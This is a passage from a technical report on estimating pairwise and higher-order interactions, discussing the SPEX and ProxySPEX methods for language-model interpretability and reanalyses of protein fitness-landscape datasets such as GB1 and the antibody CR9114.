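4. Vary the number of masks to estimate how much of the remaining error is fitting error.
5. Fit the next order. When adding pairs, also fit an equal number of random third-order terms as a control.
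6. Repeat with fresh masks, and keep the new order only if the improvement persists and is large enough to matter.

The control in step 5 tests whether pairs help merely because they give the model more coefficients. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues kept the constant and the 16 single effects, and replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 triples chosen at random from the 560 possible. They did this 50 times. The pairwise model ranked held-out masks better than the median control in all 18 settings. In every setting, the median control also made larger ordering errors than the model with only single effects, so extra coefficients alone do not explain the pairwise model's advantage.

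However, this control is only weak evidence against third-order interactions. Each random set contains about a fifth of the triples, so one strong triple would be missing from most of the 50 sets and would hardly affect the median. Checking the best sets as well could reveal such a triple, but those sets need to be tested on fresh masks because some will have done well by luck.

Erramilli applied the stopping rule to two language models, with different outcomes. In GPT-2's name-choosing circuit, a model with a separate effect for each of three groups of heads had an average error of 0.386 logits on held-out masks. Adding an interaction between the heads that copy the correct name and a group that suppresses copied names reduced the error to 0.259, and the error fell in all 200 splits of the masks that Erramilli tried. Adding an interaction between the suppressing heads and the backup heads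 left the error at 0.386, so there was little reason to include it.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli changed activations along eight directions and measured the model's tendency to refuse requests. Single effects explained 98.29% of the variance on held-out combinations, and adding all 28 pairs raised this to 98.35%. But the average error rose by 0.29%, with a 95% interval from a 3.56% increase to a 5.65% decrease. Erramilli had decided in advance that a 5% improvement would matter, and so left the pairs out. He acknowledged that the interval did not quite rule out a useful contribution from them.

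With enough data, a high-order model can predict held-out data best even when its higher orders add very little. Dupic, Phillips and Desai modelled how strongly variants of the antibody CR9114 bind to an H1 influenza strain, fitting on 80% of the variants and testing on the rest. The fifth-order model, which has 6,885 coefficients, predicted best, although the higher orders explained only a small part of the variance. An investigator who only wants to predict the outcome for most masks could stop at a much lower order.

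## Finding the few interactions that matter among many

The fifth-order antibody model from the last section needs 6,885 coefficients for 16 switches, and a fifth-order model for 100 switches would need about 79 million. Fitting them all is impractical, but if only a hundred or so are far from zero, a researcher may be able to find those without estimating the rest.

### Sparse functions and low-order functions

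A function is sparse if only a few of its Walsh coefficients are large. It is low-order if the large coefficients all belong to small sets of switches. A function can have either property without the other, and Butler and colleagues list them as separate assumptions behind their search methods.

Suppose a readout is +1 when an even number of ten particular switches are off, and −1 when an odd number are off. Its only non-zero coefficient belongs to the product of all ten switches, so it is very sparse but tenth-order, and a pairwise model explains none of its variance. Another readout might be the square of the sum of 100 switches' ±1 values. Its expansion has a constant and 4,950 pair terms, each with a coefficient of 2. A pairwise model fits this function exactly because it is second-order, but no small group of terms accounts for most of its variance.

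The percentage of coefficients that are non-zero is a poor measure of sparsity because the total is so large. Even a complete pairwise model of 100 switches uses only 5,051 of about 10³⁰ possible coefficients. A more useful measure compares the number of large coefficients with the number of readouts the investigator can collect.

The number of large coefficients also depends on the coding and the scale. The simplified antibody from earlier sections binds only if it has all eight required mutations. In the ±1 coding, this rule has 255 equally large coefficients besides the constant, and it takes 230 of them to explain 90% of the variance. In the 0/1 coding, the rule has one nonzero coefficient. With a sigmoid, it needs eight single effects.

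### Proteins need few terms but many measurements

Park and colleagues counted how many terms it takes to explain each of their 20 protein datasets. They fitted a third-order model with a sigmoid to each dataset, ranked the model's terms by the variance they explain, and added them one at a time until the model explained 90% of the variance in held-out data. Between 6 and 44 terms were enough in every dataset except one, even though the models had up to 160,000 possible terms. The exception was the dataset for the protein GB1, where the original investigators chose to mutate positions that were likely to interact.

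The number of terms needed grows slowly with the number of possible variants. Park and colleagues extrapolate that a protein with two options at each of 100 positions, which has about 10³⁰ possible variants, would need about 10,000 terms. A complete pairwise model of that protein has about half as many.

Finding the important terms takes far more data than one would expect from their number. Excluding three small datasets, Park and colleagues needed between 0.2% and 25% of all possible variants to reach 90%, with a median of 5%. The number of variants required depended little on the number of important terms and much more on how many variants were at the limits of the measurable range.

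The influenza B antibody, which needed more than 16,000 variants, shows why. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one variant above the detection floor, and the rest would all give the same reading. A sample of 16,000 would contain about 20 measurable variants, a reasonable number for estimating ten single effects. Sparsity reduces the number of unknowns but does not make a reading at the floor more informative. Park and colleagues suggest measuring single and double mutants of several different working proteins instead of sampling at random.

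The 5% figure should not be extrapolated to much larger systems. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) made accurate predictions after sampling from sets of more than 10 billion possible sequences. Five percent of such a set is more than 500 million variants.

Theory also suggests that far fewer measurements can be enough when the readouts are informative. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, the number of measurements needed grows roughly with the number of non-zero coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022), in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, combine this rule with a random model in which each position in a sequence interacts only with a small neighbourhood of others. A coefficient can be non-zero only if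 all its positions are in one neighbourhood. With 13 positions and neighbourhoods of four, at most 13 × 15 = 195 of the 8,191 non-constant coefficients can be non-zero.

Interactions in real proteins can cluster in a similar way. In the green fluorescent protein data that Park and colleagues analysed, single and pair effects among five of the 13 positions account for 86% of the variance, and nine of the ten possible pairs of those five positions interact.

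### SPEX: decoding interactions from designed masks

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find large Walsh coefficients without listing all the candidates. An earlier method from some of the same researchers searched for large Möbius coefficients but failed in practice because the Möbius representation magnifies noise.

SPEX begins with eight random patterns, each containing about half of the switches. The experimenter starts from one mask and applies every possible combination of the patterns, flipping a switch each time a pattern contains it. This gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. A Walsh transform of their readouts then gives 256 totals, called bins. By design, the masks alias the coefficients, so each bin is the sum of many of them. Two sets of switches share a bin if, for every pattern, the numbers of switches it contains from each set are both odd or both even.

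Aliasing is harmful when several large coefficients share a bin, but this is uncommon when few coefficients are large. With 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX runs the procedure with three independent sets of patterns, which raises each large coefficient's chance of being alone at least once to about 97%.

To identify the switches behind each large total, the experimenter runs the 256 masks again with the same extra pattern of switches reversed in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if the pattern contains an odd number of its switches, and otherwise stays the same. Each extra pattern therefore shows whether it contains an odd or even number of the switches in the set.

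For example, three patterns are enough to identify a single effect among seven switches:

| Extra pattern | Value if the sign changes |
|---|---|
| Switches 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| Switches 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 |
| Switches 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |

If the sign changes for only the last two patterns, their values add up to 6, so the coefficient belongs to switch 6. But an interaction between switches 2 and 4 would produce the same sign changes, so identifying larger sets requires more patterns.

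SPEX takes its extra patterns from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that engineers use to locate a few wrong bits in a message. In SPEX, the wrong bits correspond to the switches in the interaction. Testing 1,000 switches one at a time would require 1,000 extra patterns, while the code that Kang and colleagues use requires 55.

When the decoder identifies a set, SPEX estimates the set's coefficient and subtracts that coefficient from every bin that contains it, across all three groups. This may leave another large coefficient alone in one of those bins, so SPEX repeats the process until the decoder finds nothing new. SPEX uses a total of 31,488 masks for 100 switches and 43,008 for 1,000.

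The code also limits SPEX in practice to interactions among up to about five switches. Other coefficients in a bin can make the decoder misread a sign. In the version that Kang and colleagues used, the basic decoder is guaranteed to work if the number of switches in the interaction plus the number of misread signs is at most five, so it can tolerate three misread signs for a pair and none for a five-way interaction. They also use a decoder that tries several likely readings and can sometimes do better. They chose this limit because most of the strong interactions involved fewer than five switches. SPEX is therefore poorly suited to showing that interactions beyond this limit are absent.

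### How much the higher orders explain in language tasks

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified the reviews, and the switches were words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting, and the switches were the words of a paragraph. HotpotQA requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the switches were sentences.

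They do not report how many large coefficients there are of each order, or how much variance those coefficients explain. Their appendix gives the closest substitute, which is the fit of models that include every term up to a given order. The table shows the share of variance these models explain over random test masks. A dash means the model had too many terms to fit.

| Input | Singles | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fourth order | SPEX | Coefficients found by SPEX |
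|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 370 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 75% | 93% | 98% | – | 97% | 209 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – | 93% | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | – | – | – | 71% | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | – | – | 58% | 77 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% | 87% | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | – | – | 57% | 79 |

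A pairwise model leaves about 4% unexplained for the shortest reviews but about 37% for the shortest HotpotQA inputs, where even a fourth-order model leaves 16%. Fitting error is unlikely to explain the difference, because these inputs have few possible masks and the experiment measured a large share of them.

The scale may explain some of this. The readout for the question-answering tasks was based on the log-probability of the model's original answer, which can show interactions even when effects on the logits are additive. But HotpotQA questions also require the model to combine facts, so a larger share of interaction is plausible on any scale.

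SPEX performs about as well as the exhaustive models where both are feasible, although slightly worse on the longer HotpotQA inputs. Its main advantage is that it also works on inputs too long for those models. For the longest reviews, it explains 71% of the variance with an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words. It is probably missing many small effects, because it finds fewer coefficients as reviews get longer, while the unexplained variance rises from almost nothing to 29%.

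HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that people labelled individual items, not interactions. The score Kang and colleagues use has the same limitation. It measures the share of an interaction's members that people had labelled, so a single labelled sentence scores as highly as the correct group of three. A high score is good evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but weak evidence that the model combines them.

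Changing the input gives a more direct test. Kang and colleagues also gave their altered trolley problem to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. According to SPEX, many words in the last sentence, which says the reader has not stretched, pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. GPT-4o mini failed about as often, but different parts of the problem led to its errors, so an explanation for one model may not apply to another.

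### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from decision trees

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by also assuming hierarchy, which means that when an interaction is large, the interactions and single effects within it tend to be large too.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks, with each switch on half of the time.
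2. Fit gradient-boosted decision trees to the readouts. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the switches and ends in a number. Each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left.
3. Calculate the Walsh coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Re-estimate those coefficients from the original readouts, if this improves the predictions.

The third step is exact and needs no further runs of the language model. Consider a tree that reproduces the invented film-review scores from the start of this report. It splits first on whether "never" is present, then on whether "fails" is. If "never" is present, the scores are +3 and −1, or 1 + 2s, where s is +1 if "fails" is present and −1 if it is blanked. If "never" is blanked, the scores are −2 and +2, or 0 − 2s. Half the sum of these two expressions is 0.5, and half their difference is 0.5 + 2s. The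 score equals the half-sum plus the half-difference times the ±1 value for "never", so the coefficients are 0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for the pair. The algorithm works upwards through larger trees in the same way and adds up the results from all the trees.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned images, with DistilBERT, Llama and the image-and-text model CLIP. The inputs had between 60 and 512 switches. ProxySPEX typically explained 15 to 25 percentage points more of the variance than a lasso with single effects only. It matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. For both the reviews and the captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the predictions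 of the full set.

To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 reviews and 20 captioned images until it explained more than 90% of the variance in each. They then listed the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients and checked what share of their immediate subsets (for a triple, its three pairs) were also on the list. On average, more than 80% were.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because every single effect passes automatically if the constant is on the list. Suppose the list contains the constant, 139 single effects and 60 pairs, and only one switch in each pair has its single effect on the list. The score would be (140 + 60 × 0.5)/200 = 85%, even though half of the single effects expected from the pairs are missing. Scores on a stricter measure, which requires every subset of an interaction to be on the list, were lower for longer lists, but Butler and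 colleagues still consider them strong support for hierarchy.

They do not report any of these measures separately by order, or how many of the roughly 200 coefficients are for pairs, triples or larger groups. They also did not test hierarchy on the question-answering tasks, where higher-order interactions seem to matter most. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) recommends SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to find interactions in language models. It also reports further evidence that these interactions are sparse, but sparsity alone is not evidence of hierarchy.

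### Interactions that leave no lower-order trace

An exclusive-or of several switches violates the hierarchy assumption completely. The readout depends on whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, so its only non-zero coefficient besides the constant belongs to the whole set. The invented film-review scores come close to this. If they were +2, −2, −2 and +2, "never" and "fails" would together determine the score, but neither word would have an effect on average.

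Decision trees have trouble with such functions because they choose one question at a time, picking whichever reduces the error most. Suppose the readout is an exclusive-or of five switches among 100. The error does not fall until the tree has asked about all five. If the tree chooses four switches at random, the chance that all four are among the five is about 1 in 784,000. A stepwise regression that tests interactions only among switches with large single effects fails for the same reason.

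Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating functions made of ten random five-way interactions with no lower-order terms, which boosted trees predicted poorly. When they also gave every subset of those interactions its own coefficient, the trees did far better than the alternatives tested. SPEX identifies the whole set from changes of sign, so it does not rely on hierarchy. It could find the five-way exclusive-or, but a six-way one would exceed its working limit.

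Both methods can also miss a response that requires many words together, even though such a function is perfectly hierarchical. Suppose a model responds only if ten particular words are all present. If each word is kept with probability 0.5, only about one mask in 1,024 triggers the response, so 5,000 masks would trigger it about five times. This is the same difficulty as the antibody's detection floor. Keeping each word with probability 0.9 would trigger the response in 35% of masks, but SPEX's mask design does not allow this.

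We do not know how often trained networks compute functions whose high-order interactions leave no trace at lower orders. Such functions may be rare, because gradient training learns high-order interactions more easily when lower-order ones lead up to them. In biology, Eble and colleagues found that higher-order interactions among genes and among gut bacteria often arose from lower-order ones, but sometimes appeared only when they considered four genes or species together. They chose not to correct for the number of tests, so some of those cases may be false positives.

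An investigator can check for missed high-order interactions without identifying them. The method from the last section estimates the average order of a function by comparing masks that differ in one switch. Applying it to a fitted model's errors shows whether the unexplained part is mostly low-order or high-order. For the five-way exclusive-or among 100 switches, reversing one random switch changes the result 5% of the time. Comparing 2,000 pairs of masks would give an average order of about 5, with a standard error of about 0.5. An average nearer to 1 would suggest that the model had missed many small single effects instead.

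## What protein experiments show about pairs

Experimenters can measure nearly every combination of mutations in a small protein library, so they don't have to guess what a sparse sample missed. This makes proteins a good test of whether single effects and pairs are enough to explain a real system. The results suggest that they are on average, but researchers disagree about how much that average leaves out.

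### Twenty datasets from twelve proteins

The main evidence comes from the reanalysis by Park and colleagues, who searched the literature for experiments that combined every option at a chosen set of positions. They accepted a dataset if repeated measurements agreed closely (an r² above 0.9) and at least 40% of the possible variants had usable data. They also included three small datasets because earlier studies had reported high-order interactions in them.

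| Protein | Positions varied | Possible variants | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies CR6261, CH65 and CR9114 | 11 or 16 | 2,048 or 65,536 | 8 |
| ParD3, a bacterial antitoxin | 3 or 4 | 8,000 or 9,360 | 4 |
| Three enzymes (the small datasets) | 5 | 32 or 48 | 3 |
| Green fluorescent protein (GFP) | 13 | 8,192 | 1 |
| SARS-CoV-2 spike protein | 15 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Influenza hemagglutinin | 6 | 576 | 1 |
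| ParB, which binds DNA | 4 | 160,000 | 1 |
| GB1, which binds antibodies | 4 | 160,000 | 1 |

The datasets are less independent than their number suggests. They cover only 12 proteins, and eight of the datasets measure how three antibodies bind to influenza hemagglutinin.

In 12 of the datasets, each position has two options. The others allow more, up to all 20 amino acids. For these, Park and colleagues define the effect of an amino acid as the average readout of every variant that carries it, minus the overall average. The effect of a pair is the average readout of every variant that carries both amino acids, minus the overall average and the two single effects. A pairwise model can therefore have many terms. Four positions with 20 options each have 76 independent single effects, 2,166 pair effects and 27,436 triple effects.

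Park and colleagues fitted models of increasing order, all with a sigmoid. They tested them by ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the variants at random into ten groups and predicting each group from the other nine. For the three small datasets and the influenza B data, they held out repeat measurements instead, which is a weaker test of prediction.

Models with only single effects had a median R² of 0.91 across the datasets (0.92 in the paper's comparison of fits with and without the sigmoid). The best dataset reached 0.97, and all but four were above 0.75. Adding pairs raised the median to 0.96 and the minimum to 0.92. Adding triples raised R² by a median of 0.02 and never by more than 0.04.

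Some of the variance that pairs leave unexplained is noise. If two measurements of each variant agree with an r² of 0.9, the lowest that Park and colleagues accepted, noise makes up about 2.6% of the variance of their average. The median residual beyond pairs was 4%. A gain of 0.02 from triples is small compared with the total variance, but it is about half of what pairs typically left unexplained.

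A model that fits well on average can still predict a few variants badly. Park and colleagues counted the variants whose readout differed from the pairwise prediction by more than 20% of the full range. Six datasets had none, and in the others the proportion was between 0.02% and 2%. Noise may explain some of these. But 2% of a library of 65,536 variants is about 1,300, and the variants of most interest can be just as rare. In GB1, only 2.4% of variants work better than the natural protein.

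Individual high-order effects are also hard to see because each contributes little to the variance. With 20 options per position, a particular amino acid at one position appears in one variant in 20, while a particular combination of three appears in one in 8,000. If a combination of k amino acids has an effect of size e, it contributes e²/20ᵏ to the variance. A triple effect would have to be 20 times as large as a single effect to contribute as much.

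This alone does not make low-order effects dominate, because there are far more triples. If every effect in a four-position library were the same size, singles, pairs, triples and fourth-order effects would contribute in the ratio 4:6:4:1. The observed dominance of single effects therefore reflects their typically larger size, though a few triples could still be very large.

### How much importance to give the higher orders

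In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai replied to a preprint of this work. Phillips and Desai had helped produce several of the datasets. The three accept that single effects and pairs explain almost all the variance in some of these datasets, but dispute that this makes the proteins simple.

As an earlier section explained, least squares gives the same predictions whether the options are coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. In their reply, Dupic and colleagues conclude that Park and colleagues' fits match the original ones, apart from the sigmoid, and that only the interpretation has changed. They add that Park and colleagues' averages are Walsh coefficients under another name.

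Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reply in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* that coefficients can mean different things even when the predictions are identical. They add that the simple match with Walsh coefficients holds only for positions with two options. With 20 amino acids, each of their single effects combines 19 Fourier terms. Both sides are right about the mathematics, and neither point changes how much variance pairs explain.

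The more important disagreement is about whether variance explained is a good measure of how much interactions matter. Dupic and colleagues argue that high-order interactions can be widespread and still add little to the variance explained. They simulated a protein with 12 positions in which the single, pair and triple coefficients, measured from a reference sequence, had the same total size. Including the triples improved the fit only slightly.

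This happens because most of the variance from a joint requirement falls at lower orders of the Walsh expansion, as in the earlier double-mutant example. If a readout is 1 when all five switches are on and 0 otherwise, the fifth-order term accounts for 1/31, or about 3%, of the variance. Judging the requirement by that 3% would greatly underestimate it.

Dupic and colleagues' main real example is how the antibody CR9114 binds to an H1 influenza strain. A fifth-order model predicted held-out variants best. Some of its fifth-order coefficients reach 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, or about a threefold change in binding strength. Dupic and colleagues estimate the error in these coefficients at about 0.005.

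That estimate may be too low, but the conclusion does not depend on it. With 16 switches, the error in a fifth-order effect averaged over all backgrounds is one eighth of the error in a single measurement. Even if single measurements were typically off by 0.2, the error in the averaged effect would be 0.025, a twentieth of the largest coefficients.

Park and colleagues reply that when high-order terms are large but explain little variance, their size is an artefact of fitting a reference-based model by regression. They simulate five positions with three options each and no fifth-order effects. When they add a little noise and fit the complete model, the estimated fifth-order effects are larger than all the others.

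This is a serious problem for complete models, but it does not explain the CR9114 result. In the simulation, a fifth-order effect involves every position, so there are no other positions to average over, and its error is √32, or about 5.7, times the error in one measurement. In CR9114, a fifth-order effect leaves 11 other positions, so it can be averaged over 2,048 backgrounds, which makes the error about 45 times smaller.

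Park and colleagues make a better argument about the measurement scale. They find that about a third of the CR9114 variants are near an apparent ceiling on measurable binding to H1. When they fit a sigmoid, single mutations and pairs explain 95% of the variance instead of 87%. Much of the apparent high-order interaction could therefore come from the ceiling.

Dupic and colleagues doubt the ceiling exists, because the same method measured stronger binding for another antibody. Park and colleagues respond that different antibodies can have different limits, and that none of the roughly 64,000 measured variants goes far above the apparent ceiling. Dupic and colleagues had also tried a logistic transformation, which changed the order of the best model by at most one. This suggests that some interactions beyond pairs remain after the transformation, but does not show how large they are.

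### Pairs can predict the values and miss the paths

Dupic and colleagues also argue that high-order terms matter for evolution, because these terms affect which mutations are beneficial at each step. An antibody evolves from a particular ancestor, so they think effects measured from that ancestor are more relevant than averages over all backgrounds. They consider averages more suitable for populations where mating keeps reshuffling genes.

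An invented example shows how a model can predict values well and still get the paths wrong. Suppose three mutations have the readout

f = 10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ + s₁s₂s₃,

where x is 1 if the mutation is present and 0 if it is absent, and s is the same switch coded as +1 or −1. The third-order term accounts for only 2% of the variance. The best pairwise model drops it and predicts that every mutation always raises the readout, so all six orders of acquiring the mutations look possible.

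In fact, mutation 3 raises the readout by 3 if mutations 1 and 2 are both absent or both present, but lowers it by 1 if only one of them is present. If every step must raise the readout, evolution cannot take the two paths on which mutation 3 comes second. A model that explains 98% of the variance is therefore wrong about two of the six paths. It fails because mutation 3's average effect is small enough for a modest interaction to reverse.

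One of Park and colleagues' small datasets contains the five antibiotic-resistance mutations whose evolutionary paths Weinreich and colleagues counted. When the model includes a sigmoid, the effects of single mutations and pairs explain at least 92% of the variance. But in Weinreich and colleagues' analysis, which had no sigmoid, higher-order interactions affected the number of usable paths about as much as lower-order effects did.

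A ceiling alone could not have this effect, because an increasing curve does not turn an improvement into a loss. For CR9114, the useful test would be to count the paths that a pairwise model with a sigmoid gets wrong. Neither side does this in the exchange, so the claim that high-order terms shape this antibody's evolution is not yet supported by measurement, only by argument.

### GB1: a third position changes a pair

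Some of the missing measurements exist for GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. Wu, Dai and colleagues varied four of GB1's 56 positions across all 20 amino acids and obtained data on 93% of the 160,000 possible variants (*Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, 2016). Their fitness measure combines how well the protein folds and how well it binds.

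The researchers chose four positions in GB1 where they expected strong interactions. In their earlier survey of the whole protein, these positions contained 12 of the 20 strongest positive pair interactions. GB1 is therefore a harder test than most for a model that uses only single effects, and perhaps for one that also includes pair interactions but nothing higher.

Wu and colleagues divided the data into sets of 16 variants. Each set contained the natural protein, a variant with all four positions changed, and the 14 variants with only some of those changes. For the 109,235 sets with no missing variants, they calculated how much of the variance came from each order of interaction. In most sets, single effects and pairwise interactions explained most of the variance.

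The same three positions (39, 41 and 54) kept appearing in the 0.1% of sets with the strongest higher-order interaction, often with a bulky amino acid, tyrosine or tryptophan, at position 39. For example, two mutations at positions 41 and 54 interact positively when position 39 holds isoleucine, but negatively when it holds tyrosine or tryptophan.

The sign of an interaction can change with the measurement scale, but GB1 also has cases that no increasing curve could produce. On one background, two mutations at positions 41 and 54 are each harmful alone but beneficial together, a pattern geneticists call reciprocal sign epistasis. It can keep evolution from reaching a better protein, because either mutation alone makes the protein worse. When tryptophan replaces lysine at position 39, the two mutations no longer reverse each other's effects.

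The protein's structure may explain this, because the side chains at positions 39, 41 and 54 touch in its core, where space is limited. Variants that outperform the natural protein are most common when the total volume of the three side chains is between about 200 and 300 cubic ångströms. A larger side chain can therefore help when the other two are small and do harm when they are large.

This joint effect of three positions can still come from a simple rule about their total volume. If fitness fell with the square of the distance from an ideal volume, it would have only single and pair effects, since squaring a sum gives products of at most two terms. A range of tolerated volumes with sharper edges would produce triple effects too. A sigmoid cannot represent either rule because it only rises or only falls. Volume is probably only part of the explanation, and Wu and colleagues mention changes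 in the protein's shape and flexibility as other possible causes.

Wu and colleagues found that in 29 of the sets, the variant with all four mutations was the only peak, meaning the only variant that no single change within the set could improve. Four mutations can be acquired in 24 different orders, but in each of these sets, at most 12 orders raised fitness at every step, and in one set only one order did.

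They then removed the third- and fourth-order terms and recounted the usable paths in the sets that still had a single peak. On average, the number of paths seemed to fall, so the higher-order terms had been opening paths in these sets more often than closing them. A separate measure, based on how often pairs of mutations reversed each other's effects, showed no consistent change. These results support Dupic and colleagues' claim that higher orders affect paths, although the positions studied were chosen for their strong interactions.

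Evolution can also escape a trap indirectly, by gaining a mutation at a third position and losing it later. Wu and colleagues prove that two of the three forms of this detour require higher-order interaction. Another indirect path is to switch temporarily to a different amino acid at one of the two original positions, which involves no third position.

The second way was much more common. Each trap had an average of 1.2 such switches, compared with 0.27 detours through a third position. When indirect paths were allowed, the share of variants that could reach all 15 peaks fitter than the natural protein rose from 34% to 93%. Most of this flexibility came from the many options at each position, so a library with only two options per position could make evolution look more constrained than it is.

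### A fluorescent protein and a bacterial promoter

Pairs matter more in GFP than in the typical dataset. In 2019, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan published brightness measurements for GFP variants with combinations of mutations at 13 positions. In Park and colleagues' analysis of these data, single effects account for 57% of the variance and pairs for 38%. Higher-order effects, noise and errors in the sigmoid account for the remaining 5% or so.

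The important pairs are among five positions that surround the light-emitting part of the protein. Only four of these interactions are large, but together they can raise the ratio of working to non-working protein by a factor of 2,400. A model with only single effects would miss this increase. Pairs describe most of what happens, even though one might expect joint effects of three or more positions in such a tight cluster.

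Results for the *lac* promoter, a stretch of bacterial DNA that controls gene activity, seem to go further in this direction. Otwinowski and Nemenman analysed Kinney and colleagues' measurements of how strongly 129,000 mutated versions of the promoter, with up to 75 positions varying, activated the gene. They estimated that noise made up 10% to 24% of the variance. Single effects explained 57% to 67% of the remaining variance, and pairs added about 7%. For the 22 positions where proteins bind to the DNA, pairs added 14% to 20%. Adding triples at these positions did not improve predictions of held-out data.

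Otwinowski and Nemenman find no evidence of third-order effects in these data, but note that a larger dataset might reveal some. The test was not very sensitive. The sequences had an average of 6.8 mutations each, which changed about 9% of their positions. If the mutations were evenly spread, any particular three would appear together in only about four of the 129,000 sequences. The third-order model had almost 48,000 coefficients to estimate, and the readout was a noisy score from 1 to 9.

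Single and pair effects together account for roughly 64% to 74% of the explainable variance over the whole promoter. The rest could include weak pair effects that the sparsity penalty removed and higher-order effects too scattered to detect. The result is good evidence against a few strong and common triples, but it provides little evidence either way about many weak ones.

The promoter study also shows how cross-validation can fail. The model that predicted held-out sequences best gave implausibly high values for random sequences. The held-out sequences did not reveal this problem because, like the training sequences, they were close to the natural one. Otwinowski and Nemenman chose a stronger penalty, which kept predictions for random sequences within a plausible range. The model with the weaker penalty had many more interactions and many local peaks, so the choice of penalty changed how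 complex the system appeared.

### What the libraries leave out

The largest limitation is that each library varies only a few positions and holds the rest of the protein constant. Like the gaps in sampled masks discussed earlier, this can make a higher-order interaction look like a lower-order one. When one of the positions involved is fixed, a three-way interaction looks like part of a pair effect, and a pair interaction looks like part of a single-position effect.

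The four positions chosen in GB1 form only four of the protein's 27,720 possible triples. A three-way interaction with one member outside the four would appear as a pairwise interaction or not appear at all. Park and colleagues found no relation between the number of positions in a dataset and the variance that the lower orders explained. This is reassuring, but they studied no dataset with more than 16 positions.

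Holding most positions constant probably also preserves the protein's overall shape, or fold. Park and colleagues suggest this may be why they found so little high-order interaction. Two amino acids interact because the fold brings them together, so a mutation that changed the fold would change many pair interactions at once. Testing this would require a library that contains several different folds. Proteins that switch between shapes as part of their function could also be more complex, and most of the datasets record only one function.

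The choice of mutations may also favour simplicity. Experimenters often picked positions that differ between related working proteins. The CR9114 library, for example, combines mutations that separate a mature antibody from its ancestor, so the variant with none of them and the variant with all of them both work. Such libraries leave out mutations that no working relative has carried. Park and colleagues think the choice of positions is unlikely to have biased their results, since some libraries contain clustered positions and others contain scattered ones. The GB1 data partly support this view, because pairs still explain at least 92% of the variance at positions chosen for strong interaction.

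Newer experiments cover far more variants but do not yet settle the question. The models in Faure and colleagues' 2024 study of protein stability made accurate predictions from single and pair effects. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Simplified Rules for Predicting Protein Behavior* (2024) notes that these models did not capture interactions among three or more mutations. The predictions' accuracy limits how large such interactions can be on average, but the study did not measure them.

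Park and colleagues also cite their own group's study of how a protein recognises different DNA sequences, which found that high-order interactions were relatively unimportant. Few experiments change much of a protein at once. *Recent advances in the study of the protein universe and its evolution*, an online discussion, quotes a *Science* paper on proteins with randomised cores and surfaces, which states that experimenters have tested extremely few such variants of any protein.

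### What carries over to networks

A typical test of network features resembles a protein library in that the experimenter starts from a working system, varies a few parts and holds the rest constant. The protein results are therefore a reason to try a pairwise model first and to expect it to predict most masks reasonably well, but the pair effects it finds may not hold in another context. If Ma and colleagues' 16 features interact with a seventeenth that stays on throughout the test, the measured effects of the 16 include that interaction and could change on a prompt where the seventeenth is off.

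A second test that varies some of the features the first held constant would show how much the pair effects depend on them. If the pair effects change, there is a higher-order interaction that the first test could not detect. This second test is easier to run in a network than in a protein, because the experimenter can change the masks without making new molecules.

The protein studies also suggest reporting more than the average fit. Park and colleagues counted the variants that were badly predicted. An investigator can similarly report the share of masks on which the pairwise prediction is off by more than 20% of the range, and list the masks with the largest errors. If the masks that matter are rare, such as those that produce a particular unwanted answer, the investigator should test them separately, because a random sample may include too few of them to affect R².

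Paths matter in networks when someone changes components one at a time. For example, a researcher might simplify a network by removing components, keeping each removal only if the readout does not fall. Whether a removal passes depends on which components are already gone. As in the example with three mutations, a pairwise model that explains 98% of the variance could predict that a removal is harmless when it lowers the readout. The risk is greatest for components with small average effects, which are the ones a researcher is most likely to remove. Measuring the readout again after each removal would catch such an error, but would require one more run of the network per step.

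## What network design and training imply about order

Biologists have to measure a protein's interactions, but a researcher can work out some of a network's interactions from its weights, which determine how earlier features combine to set a later one. Two kinds of calculation inside networks combine features only in pairs. But a network chains many calculations together and applies nonlinear functions between them, so it can produce interactions of any order. How many of these it learns depends partly on training.

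### Where second order is exact

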